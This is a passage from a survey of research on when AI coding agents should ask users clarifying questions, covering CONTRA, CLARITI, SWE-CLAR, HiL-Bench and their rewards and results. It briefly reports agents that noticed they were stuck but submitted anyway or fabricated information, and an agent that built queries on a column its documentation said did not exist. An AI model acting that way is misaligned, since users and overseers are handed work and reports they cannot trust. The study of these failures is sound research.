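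With the intent agent, Claude asked on 344 of the 500 tasks, about three questions each time. The published percentages imply that it resolved 66% of these tasks, compared with about 44% when it couldn't ask. On the other 156 tasks, it resolved 120, and the version that couldn't ask resolved 121. Edwards and Schuster conclude that the system saves its questions for the harder tasks, and these numbers support that. But the numbers don't establish that questions were unnecessary on the 156 tasks, because Claude still failed 36 of them and a detail from the full issue might have helped it resolve some.

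The ask rates all come from tasks with details removed, so they don't measure the false alarm rate that matters in daily use, which is how often the agent would interrupt someone whose request was already complete.

With Kimi instead of Claude, the same design asked questions far more often, on 87% of tasks and with an average of 8.7 questions, but the resolved rate was the same. Claude's roughly 1,050 questions led to 73 more resolved tasks than not asking, or about 7 points per question if a resolved task is worth 100. If a question burdens the user by more than that, the average question wasn't worth asking, although the best ones may have been.

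### CONTRA: test whether the answer would change the program

A model's sense that something is unclear is weak evidence that the answer matters. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks whether it matters by writing programs for different answers and running them. The method needs no training and has three stages.

*Discovery* collects candidate questions. In each round, a language model writes some questions after seeing the existing list and others from the request alone, then merges duplicates. The rounds stop when two in a row add nothing new or the method reaches a fixed limit. For each remaining question, the model writes two plausible answers that fit the request and differ only on that point.

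*Qualification* removes questions in three checks:

1. The question must concern what the program should do.
2. The request must not already answer it. To reject a question here, the model has to quote the text that settles it.
3. The two answers must lead to different behaviour. The model writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts for an answer only if at least two of its three programs agree. The question passes if the two answers give different outputs on at least one input.

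*Selection* picks one question at a time from those that pass. After each reply, the model checks which questions still need an answer from the user. It may stop at any point and can ask at most five questions.

Suppose a user requests a function that returns the most frequent word in a text. One candidate question is how to break ties, and its answers might be "take the word that appears first" and "take the first alphabetically". For the input "tea milk milk tea", two of the three programs for the first answer return "tea" and one, because of a bug, returns "milk". All three programs for the second answer return "milk". The majority outputs differ, so the question passes despite the bug. A question about whether to count words with a dictionary or a sorted list would fail the first check.

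An older method, ClarifyGPT, also runs programs, but it samples them all from the same request and asks a question when their outputs differ. The bug above would have caused a difference even if the request had been clear. CONTRA's comparison ties the difference to a specific question and reduces the effect of isolated bugs. However, it counts a difference on one rare input as much as a difference on every input, so it can show that an answer could matter but not how much the user would care.

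### Better questions, slightly better programs

Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of short programming problems with a list of the questions each one needs. They used 419 problems with missing requirements and 80 complete ones. Precision is the share of questions asked that match a new entry on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the agent covers. The figures are averages over four agents, each using a different model: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

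| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| Ask or Assume | 33.0% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

CONTRA had the highest F1 with every agent, from 35% with GPT-5-mini to 50% with Gemini. It still missed more than 60% of the listed questions. Many were already missing before selection, since the questions that passed qualification covered only 50% of the list.

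The intent agent from *Ask or Assume?* barely improved on direct prompting here. These problems have no repository to explore and no long history to read, so the result doesn't contradict the gain on SWE-bench. It suggests that separating the two roles is less useful when there is little to inspect beyond the request.

Finding more of the right questions had little effect on whether the programs passed the tests. With GPT-5.5, recall rose from 15% under direct prompting to 37% under CONTRA, but the pass rate rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini, the pass rate rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. The percentages fit a set of 328 problems, in which case the gains would be seven and four problems. Perhaps the models usually guess the intended reading anyway, or the tests rarely cover the disputed cases. Either way, a match with the benchmark's list is weak evidence that a question was worth the user's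 time.

Fang and colleagues also measured false alarms, using the model Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code and CONTRA each asked a question on 5% of the 80 complete problems, and OpenHands asked on 32.5%. Claude Code's rate was low partly because it asked little overall. It covered only 6% of the needed questions, while CONTRA covered 21%. These false-alarm rates are all far below the 82–93% in *Human Interventions as Labels*, so how often an agent asks needlessly depends heavily on the model and its instructions.

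The execution check also takes a lot of work, because each candidate needs six programs. A faster version checks a question only after the selector chooses it, which cuts the qualification work by 66–96%. Its F1 stayed within 1.8 points of the full method's for three agents but fell from 50% to 36% with Gemini.

Fang and colleagues built a Claude Code plugin for repositories that runs after the agent has finished. It lists choices the agent made without instructions, and for some it writes an alternative patch and a test that distinguishes the two. On 40 small tasks from real projects, the plugin listed 262 decisions, including 116 that were missing from the agent's own report and came from an independent review. This handoff differs because the human corrects finished work. The evaluation counts reported decisions but doesn't measure whether developers ended up with better code.

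### Asking What Matters: estimating the value of an answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI, the small model from the Sphinx example, to ask questions that the user can answer and whose answers would help solve the task. It asks all its questions in one message, before a separate agent starts work.

To find out which information helps, they first read experts' comments on 112 badly underspecified issues and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote each of the 500 Verified issues three times, leaving out different categories each time. On a sample of 700 rewrites, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full issues to 23.7%.

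They divided this effect among the categories with *Shapley values*. A model learns to predict success from the categories present, and a category's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over every order in which the categories could be added. In an invented example with two categories, the predicted success rate is 20% with neither, 35% with only the error message, 25% with only the steps to reproduce the problem, and 50% with both. The error message adds 15 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its value is 20 points. The steps add 5 points if they come first and 15 if they come second, so their value is 10 points.

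Scaled to add up to 1, the measured weights were:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | 0.163 |
| Steps to reproduce | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 |
| External references | 0.065 |

The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap. The weights also come from absolute values, so they show how much a category influenced the predicted success but not whether it raised or lowered it. The paper is inconsistent about how often each category is missing. In its table, error information is missing from 65% of issues and expected behaviour from 33%, while the text reverses the two figures. The paper's claim that the most commonly missing information isn't the most useful relies on the figures in the text. If the table is right, error information is both the most commonly missing and the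 most useful.

The weights also depend on the kind of task. SWE-bench is mostly bug reports, where an error message can lead the agent to the faulty file. In the earlier example of a page showing when each customer was "last active", the useful question was about expected behaviour, which has the second-lowest weight. A team that mainly requests new features would need to estimate its own weights.

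### Which questions users can answer

For the other property, GPT-5 judged questions against both versions of an issue. A question is *answerable* if the full issue contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. It is *redundant* if the shortened issue contains the answer, and *unanswerable* if neither does. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can observe or copy, such as an error trace or the output of a command. Unanswerable ones were about internal workings, such as the order in which software components run.

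A user may know more than they wrote in an issue. The LaTeX file that GPT-5 requested is missing from the Sphinx issue, for example, but a user could have produced one by running the build again. The definition is stricter than reality in this respect, but it stops the simulated user from revealing details of the fix, which was the risk with a simulated human who knows the answer.

### From these estimates to a reward

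The training reward has four parts, each scored by a language model:

1. *Non-redundancy* is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer.
2. *Diversity* is the share that don't resemble one another or questions asked about other issues.
3. *Answerability* is the share that the full issue answers.
4. *Relevance* depends on the average weight of the questions' categories.

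The total is the average of the four:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}}\right)$$

The order matters because a set of questions that fails one stage gets a reward of zero and skips the remaining stages. Without this rule, the model could get a high answerability score by asking for things the user has already written or by repeating stock questions that suit any bug report.

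Applying the paper's labels and weights to the Sphinx issue shows why the reward favours CLARITI's questions:

| Model | Questions | Answerable | Average category weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 4 | 2 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 3 | 0.16 |
| CLARITI | 3 | 3 | 0.22 |

The reward has no penalty for asking the human a question, so it limits the number of questions only indirectly, because a weak question lowers the averages. It also gives no credit for covering everything that's missing, so one excellent question can score higher than three good ones. For one issue in the plotting library Matplotlib, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable and GPT-5 nano's were all redundant. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think CLARITI's restraint is probably a by-product of the reward.

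Rewarding the finished code would have been more direct, but scoring each set of questions would then require a complete run of up to 30 steps. The four-part reward instead requires only a few judgements by a language model.

### Training and results

CLARITI started as Qwen3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. It was trained with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 pairs of shortened issues and questions, then with reinforcement learning on another 1,000 issues. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, generates several sets of questions for each issue and makes the better-scoring sets more probable. The training issues came from different repositories than the test issues.

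In the test, a fixed coding agent built on Seed OSS 36B worked on 250 shortened issues. GPT-5 simulated the user and answered questions using the full issue. The table also includes versions of CLARITI trained without some stages.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
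| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI, supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| None needed (full issue) | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is three tasks out of 250, which could easily be chance. More usefully, it matched GPT-5 with two fewer questions per task. All the questions arrive in one message, so asking fewer shortens the interruption without reducing the number of interruptions. The user would still face some frustration, because the full issue contained answers to only about one in three of CLARITI's questions.

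Reinforcement learning made a large difference here, as it did for ReHAC. With supervised fine-tuning alone, asking questions led to hardly more solved tasks than asking none. The reason is less clear. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute the failure of the version trained without the answerability reward to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's input. But GPT-5 nano asked twice as many questions, with an equal share unanswerable, and they still helped. The supervised version asked a larger share of answerable questions than the finished model but solved far fewer tasks. Answerability and relevance scores alone therefore don't predict success well. Some of the differences may also come from chance in training, since each row covers only one trained version.

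A simple rule might achieve part of the same effect. About 26% of CLARITI's questions are about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Instructing GPT-5 to "ask at most three questions, and request the exact faulty output first" would apply the two main lessons of the analysis without training. The comparison doesn't include such a prompt or Qwen3 8B before training, so it shows that a small trained model can match a large prompted one, but not that the training was necessary.

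### How much asking recovers on whole projects

A commission for new software can lack most of its requirements, whereas a bug report may lack three or four details. *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. The agent sees an incomplete request and some project files. It can ask a simulated client unlimited questions, but only before it starts to code. It passes a task only if the software meets every requirement.

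| Agent | No questions | Questions before coding | Complete requirements | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

Asking questions closed 81% of the gap for Luna and 76% for Flash when success is measured by individual requirements instead of whole tasks. The agents obtained most of what they needed, but one missing requirement is enough to fail a task.

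The agents stopped asking too early. Across nine models, the client had fully disclosed on average only 34–54% of the initially hidden requirements when the agent ended the conversation, although it could have asked more questions. The agents could infer some of the rest from the project files. A monitor watching for errors would never detect these missed handoffs, because the agent has not made an error yet.

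Even when a user answers a question fully, the agent may not use the answer correctly. When Li and colleagues later quizzed the agents on requirements that the client had fully explained, 3–6% of their answers were wrong and another 2–15% were incomplete.

### Early and late answers

An answer can lose value while the agent works on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit:

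$$\text{VOI}(t) \le \text{VOI}(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big)$$

VOI is the value of the information, $t$ is the point in the run when it arrives, and $C(t)$ is the share of actions so far that depended on it. If 60% of those actions were based on a guess, the answer can be worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start. This limit assumes the agent can't undo them.

To measure the effect, the experiment removed information from tasks and supplied it at fixed points in the run, whether or not the agent would have asked. Each point is set as a percentage of the number of actions the same model needs with full instructions. A task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with never supplying the information. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains software issues.

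| Missing information | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: the goal | +38 | +4 | −1 |
| MCP-Atlas: which input to use | +13 | +3 | −8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: the goal | +40 | +21 | +25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: which input to use | +37 | +16 | +12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: a constraint | +25 | +18 | +12 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal halfway through a task is almost useless. On the software tasks, an answer about the goal kept more than half of its early value even 90% of the way through, probably because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can take back an action in an online service. The software results therefore don't support the abstract's claim, generalised from results like those on MCP-Atlas, that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

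The software figures are rough, however. They come from 18 task variants and three models. In some tasks the agent needs only one action with full instructions, so all five injection points fall on that action, which makes late answers look better than they are. For a fourth type of information, background knowledge, agents with the full instructions did worse than agents without them, which Gulati and colleagues attribute to sampling variability. The figures support asking early but give no exact deadline for coding tasks.

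By default, models didn't ask clarifying questions early. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Allowing questions throughout the run doesn't necessarily help either. When Li and colleagues let agents alternate between asking and coding, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%. The agents also understood the requirements less well at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. Alternatively, the agents may have asked less thoroughly at the outset because they could ask later. Comparing the number and timing of questions in the two arrangements would help separate these explanations.

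This seems to conflict with *Ask or Assume?*, where the better system asked many of its questions in the middle of the run, but the tasks differ. A bug may reveal what is unclear only after the agent has read the code, while the client for a new project knows most of the requirements from the start. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients revealed after the initial request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. On this evidence, a separate round of questions before coding is the better default for new software. For repairs, the agent probably needs to read the code before it asks.

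### Comparing trained and untrained methods

The share of the gap closed puts the two SWE-bench studies on a common scale:

| Study and coding agent | Who asks | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Schuster, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The coding agent itself | 41% |
| Edwards and Schuster, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Separate intent agent, untrained | 94% |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Seed OSS 36B | GPT-5, untrained | 69% |
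| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, Seed OSS 36B | CLARITI, trained | 75% |

The two results are not directly comparable, so the 19-point gap does not show that the untrained intent agent is better than the trained model, CLARITI. The studies removed different information from the issues and used coding agents of very different strength. The intent agent could also ask repeatedly after seeing the code, while CLARITI had one chance before work began. A stronger coding agent may make better use of the same answer, which would raise the share even if the questions were no better.

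The simulated users may differ in reliability too. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked every reply from the simulated client before the agent saw it. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, about 300 of which were wrong even though the client had the complete requirements. A study without such a check may penalize a good question because the answer was bad.

Only comparisons within a study hold these conditions fixed. CLARITI and GPT-5 were tested on the same issues, with the same coding agent and simulated user. CLARITI asked fewer questions but did not clearly succeed more often. CONTRA and the intent agent were also tested on the same problems with the same models, and CONTRA's execution check found more of the needed questions. Neither study compares a trained method with CONTRA or the intent agent.

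CLARITI's test also contained no complete issues, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Training only on incomplete issues does little to teach a model when no question is needed. HiL-Bench addresses this with a score, Ask-F1, that counts both needless and missed questions, and trains an agent on it.

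## HiL-Bench: training an agent to ask about missing requirements

CLARITI asks all its questions before the coding starts, so it can only ask about gaps that are visible in the request. Other gaps appear later, for example when an agent opens a database and finds seven rating columns, any of which could be the "overall" rating the user mentioned. In April 2026, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, released HiL-Bench, 300 tasks with gaps of this kind. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks and how they were used to train a model to ask better questions.

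Half of the tasks are software issues from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half come from BIRD, a collection of questions in English that the agent answers by writing a SQL query for a database. Trinh and colleagues chose originals that top models solve about 85% of the time with complete information. Human annotators then removed or obscured three to five requirements in each task. They call each of these gaps a *blocker*, and the benchmark contains 1,131 of them, in three types:

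| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | The user wants a count of "quick pit stops" but gives no time limit for "quick" |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | The user wants data on "countries in the Middle East", and people differ on which countries belong |
| Contradictory information | 22% | One requirement is to preserve the attribution data in referral links, another is to sanitize the links, and no rule gives either priority |

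A blocker must have one exact answer that the agent can neither find in its environment nor easily guess. A common default such as three retries doesn't qualify, because an experienced developer would guess it. Two automatic checks enforce these rules. Reference models that can't ask must pass the task at most 5% of the time, and at least one model must pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

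The rules isolate the skill of asking, but they also remove part of the handoff decision. In everyday work, an agent often encounters a missing requirement where the usual default is probably right and a question isn't worth the interruption. In HiL-Bench, every blocker can make the whole task fail, so the agent never has to weigh a small gain against the user's time.

### How ask_human() answers

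The agent asks for help by calling the ask_human() tool with a question. Llama 3.3 70B compares the question with the task's list of blockers, each of which has a description, an exact answer and several sample questions. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Llama only matches questions to blockers, so it can't invent an answer or reveal other details of the solution.

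The tool rejects a question that is too broad to identify a single blocker, and it answers only one part of a question that covers two, so an agent does best by asking about each blocker separately. In Claude Code, by contrast, the agent can ask up to four questions in one interruption, which most users would probably prefer to four separate stops.

Llama, the simulated human, also makes mistakes. Compared with human labels, it had 97% precision and 91% recall, so it rejected about 9% of valid questions. If those errors were independent, an agent that asked one valid question about each of four blockers, and didn't rephrase the rejected ones, would get all four answers in about 69% of runs. Trinh and colleagues added sample questions to the tasks with the most rejections until Llama accepted more than 85% of valid questions on every task. Llama's remaining errors still account for part of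 the agents' measured shortfall.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh and colleagues tested whether the blockers appear late by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL tasks with ask_human() but no way to inspect the database, run queries or read the business documents. The share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the request itself.

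A policy that asks everything before looking at the environment would therefore miss most of these blockers. The experiment removed reading and execution together, so it doesn't show that the agent has to start writing queries before it can ask. An agent that read the database's documentation first and then asked all its questions might do nearly as well as one that also ran queries. The experiment covers only SQL, so the size of the effect on software tasks is unknown.

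### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with Ask-F1, which combines two shares. Precision $P$ is the share of its questions that target a blocker, and recall $R$ is the share of blockers that its questions resolve:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions. Four of the questions each resolve a different blocker. Precision is 4/50 = 8% and recall is 4/5 = 80%, so Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88 = 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

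If every relevant question resolves a new blocker, Ask-F1 equals twice the number of hits divided by the number of questions plus the number of blockers, which is 8/55 in the example. One more question therefore raises the expected score if its chance of resolving a new blocker is more than half the current score. This threshold is 30% at an Ask-F1 of 60%, and 10% at an Ask-F1 of 20%.

Ask-F1 thus implicitly penalizes asking, but the penalty depends on how well the agent is already doing, not on how much the user minds being interrupted. Two agents with the same score can also suit different users. In April, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored around 30–36% on software tasks, but GPT-5.4 asked 1.8 questions per task and Opus asked 4.7.

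### Scores from April to December 2026

The main measure is pass@3, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of three runs. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the best scores in December 2026 were 79.7% for Muse Wonder 1.0, 77.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 76.0% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. The margins of error are around four or five points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

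Opus 4.6 had the highest score in April, at 24%, but the leaderboard now lists it at 38.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has also gone from 20% to 35.3%, while GPT-5.4's score has barely changed. Scale Labs doesn't explain the changes, so the rise from 38% to 80% is a safer measure of improvement since April than the rise from 24%.

The rise is still large. In April, Opus 4.6 solved about 80% of the tasks when given all the information, and the best models now do about as well when they have to ask for what is missing. With full information, they would probably solve more than 80%, so some of the gap is likely to remain.

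The April results are more detailed:

| Model and domain | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, with ask_human() | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
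| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| **Software** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

The fall in pass rates looks larger than the weakness in asking that causes it, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in 14% of runs and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. That is close to the 39% Opus achieved on SQL. The same calculation gives less than 1% for GPT-5.4, which passed 17%, so either its useful questions were concentrated on certain tasks or it sometimes passed without resolving every blocker.

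All four models found fewer than 40% of the blockers in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fill the gaps in these tasks with the many common engineering patterns they know, but more easily recognize an undefined business term in a database as a gap.

### Different models, different errors

Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type of error. The two GPT models failed mostly by acting on false beliefs. When the user asked for mentorship badges, for example, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another run, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column called economic_resilience, although the documentation stated that the column didn't exist in the production database. Giving these models the question tool changed little, because an agent doesn't ask about a gap it hasn't detected.

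Trinh and colleagues describe a different problem for Claude Opus 4.6: the model notices it is stuck but submits an answer anyway. They report a rate of 45%, which is nine of the 20 SQL runs where Claude pursued the wrong goal or fabricated information. These runs were all from the condition without ask_human(), so Claude had no one to ask. With the tool available, the count was eight of 20, compared with 12 of 34 for GPT-5.3 Codex. This is weak evidence that Claude is unusual in this respect.

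Claude's results on the software tasks suggest that it had trouble choosing what to ask about. It asked 4.7 questions per task, more than the average of 3.6 blockers, but only about one in four questions addressed a blocker. Encouraging it to ask more might not have helped much on these tasks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on SQL, and many were too broad. Once it could ask, its tool failures fell from 50 to 17. Runs in which it never made the critical call fell from 28 to three, and incorrect calls fell from 19 to 14. Trinh and colleagues stress that incorrect calls rose from 38% to 82% of tool failures, but that share rose because the other failures fell more sharply. Judging by these counts, asking helped Gemini get past its stalls and didn't make its other errors more common.

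### How much the instructions matter

These tests used SWE-agent, a research harness whose standing instructions tell the agent to ask the human when it can't resolve something alone. A follow-up paper, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), tested the tasks in harnesses that developers use every day. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of them, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Both harnesses have their own question tools, but the agents rarely used them, in some cases because the harness discourages or prevents questions once implementation has begun.

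The researchers then added written guidance about when and how to ask, and a custom ask_human() tool. Codex's pass rate rose to 53% and Claude Code's to 15%. Most of Codex's improvement came with blunt instructions, such as a warning that it would fail the task if it didn't ask. With these instructions, Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per run. The same wording added only 0.9 questions per run in Claude Code and brought its pass rate to 12%.

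Claude Code responded better to another change. The original guidance let the agent skip a question if it believed the answer was in the code. Replacing this with a rule to ask even when the code implied an answer raised Claude Code's pass rate by 22%, apparently in relative terms, but did nothing for Codex. Such a rule can only help in HiL-Bench, because the code there never contains the answer. On an ordinary project, it would cause false alarms, because the agent would ask about things it could have looked up.

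A prompted policy can thus improve greatly without any training, but the best wording depends on the model and harness. Even with the best instructions, the agents missed too many blockers. Trinh and colleagues conclude that agents know how to ask but not when. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) supports this with a more direct test on 163 incomplete descriptions of research ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.6 out of 100 for its attempts to clarify a description when it had to find the gap itself, and 80.6 when the researchers told it what the gap was. Claude's many unsuccessful questions on the software tasks fit this conclusion only if most of them were about the wrong thing, rather than badly worded questions about the right thing.

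### A reward for finding blockers

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B with reinforcement learning, using LoRA, as ReHAC does. They trained one version on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and kept 30 tasks in each domain for testing. They trained the agent itself, so it learned when to ask while also doing the work.

Ask-F1 gives only one score per run, so the training reward has two parts. Each question earns 0.3 if it targets a blocker, and loses 0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a question about a blocker the agent has already resolved. At the end of the run, the agent also earns the share of blockers it found:

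$$R = \sum_{t} r_{\text{step}}(q_t) + \frac{|B_{\text{found}}|}{|B|}$$

Here $q_t$ is a question asked at step $t$, $B$ is the set of blockers in the task, and $B_{\text{found}}$ is the set that the agent asked about. The table applies the formula to a task with four blockers:

| Agent's behaviour | From questions | From coverage | Total reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
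| 1 question, 1 blocker found | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 40% |
| 4 questions, 4 blockers found | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 100% |
| 20 questions, 4 blockers found | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 33% |
| 40 questions, 4 blockers found | −2.4 | 1 | −1.4 | 18% |

The reward penalizes needless questions less than Ask-F1 does. Asking twenty questions and finding every blocker earns slightly more reward than asking a single question that finds one blocker, although it gets a lower Ask-F1. On a task with four blockers, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new one, so the agent can ask five useless questions for each useful one and still increase its reward. Trinh and colleagues chose the uneven amounts to encourage the model to explore. This makes sense for a model that starts out asking few useful questions, but it may produce an agent that asks too much.

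This reward also doesn't penalize useful questions, whereas ReHAC subtracts λ for every handoff. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task, so any rise in the pass rate has to come from the agent using the answers it gets.

### Results and transfer

*HiL Bench*, Scale's copy of the paper, includes a chart of results on the 30 test tasks in each domain. The figures for training on one domain and testing on the other are based on the most likely reading of the chart's labels.

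| Test tasks and measure | Before training | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL, Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| SQL, pass@3 | 11% | – | 24% |
| Software, Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Software, pass@3 | 1% | – | 7% |

Training improved the questions considerably. On SQL, the small model reached about the same Ask-F1 as Gemini 3.1 Pro had on the full set, but on software it remained below all four April models. Both precision and recall rose, so the model wasn't just asking more questions of the same quality.

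The effect on task completion is much less certain. With 30 test tasks, a gain of 13 points amounts to about four more SQL tasks completed, and a gain of six points to about two more software tasks. Differences that small could be due to chance, and the paper reports no margins of error. The Ask-F1 results are more reliable because they are based on more than 100 blockers in each domain.

Trinh and colleagues compare the trained model only with the same model before training. They don't test Qwen3 with stronger instructions, although such instructions gave Codex an extra 46 percentage points in their follow-up. They also don't test a fixed trigger, such as requiring the agent to ask about every undefined term before it submits its work. The experiment shows that training can improve an agent's questions, but not that it was the best or cheapest way to do so.

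### Did the model learn to recognize uncertainty?

Scale's announcement of *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents transfer as the most important finding. A model trained only on SQL asked better questions about software. This is a stronger test of transfer than ReHAC's, where every kind of test task also appeared in training. The announcement concludes that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than patterns specific to one domain, but the numbers support only part of that conclusion.

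Training on SQL raised Ask-F1 on software by 8 points, compared with 17 from training on software. Training on software raised Ask-F1 on SQL by 12 points, compared with 28 from training on SQL. More than half of the improvement in each domain therefore depended on training in that domain.

The part that did transfer may have done so because the model learned to recognize gaps. The model may also have just become more willing to use the tool, which could have helped a good deal because Qwen3 started with an Ask-F1 of only 4% on software. The large effect of blunt instructions on Codex makes this second explanation more plausible, since a warning to ask can make a model more willing to ask but is unlikely to teach it to recognize gaps it couldn't recognize before.

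Readiness to ask wouldn't by itself explain why precision also rose on the unfamiliar domain. The model may have learned that ask_human() accepts narrow questions about one exact value and rejects broad ones, whether the subject is a database or a web application. It may also have learned that every task contains three to five answers to collect. Either lesson would carry over from SQL to software within HiL-Bench but be of limited use outside it.

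Further tests could separate these explanations. Researchers could vary the number of blockers from zero to five and check whether the number of questions changes with it. They could also hide some answers in the project's files. A model that recognizes uncertainty it can't resolve would look there first and ask only about the rest, while one that had learned to ask about every vague term would ask anyway. Replacing ask_human() with a person, or with a differently built simulated human, would show how much of the skill depends on the tool.

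### Complete tasks and real users

Every HiL-Bench task requires the agent to ask, so the benchmark can't measure whether an agent avoids asking when a task is clear. A model that asked four questions about every task, however clear, could still score well. Ask-F1 is undefined for a task with no blockers, because recall would divide by zero.

Most everyday requests may need no question. Suppose, for illustration, that a trained agent asks four questions on every task, even when nothing is missing, and that half of them are useful when the task is incomplete. If only 20 of 100 requests are incomplete, it asks 400 questions and 40 are useful. Its precision is then 10%, down from 50% when every task is incomplete, although its score on HiL-Bench would be the same.

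Other benchmarks include the missing comparison with complete tasks. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs every blocked task with the original task that the agent could complete, so asking is right in one and needless in the other. In their test of CONTRA, Fang and colleagues count questions about complete problems as errors when they calculate precision. HiL-Bench could easily adopt either approach, since each of its tasks was originally complete.

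The software and SQL halves of HiL-Bench involve different work but share the same company, rules for blockers, question tool and simulated human, so transfer between them doesn't show whether an agent's training would transfer to a different person. A real user may not know the exact value, may answer two questions at once, or may not care which of two behaviours the agent chooses. HiL-Bench excludes all of these situations by requiring each blocker to have a single exact answer.

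The reward also requires a list of everything missing from each task. Trinh and colleagues describe the reward as verifiable without human annotation, which is true only once that list exists. For HiL-Bench, domain experts wrote the blockers, and each task went through five or six rounds of human review. A company that wanted to train an agent on its own projects would have to do similar work or remove information automatically, as in CLARITI's training. Automatic removal gives less assurance that the missing details matter and that the agent can't find them elsewhere.

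## HiSentinel: a small trained monitor that allows, redirects or pauses

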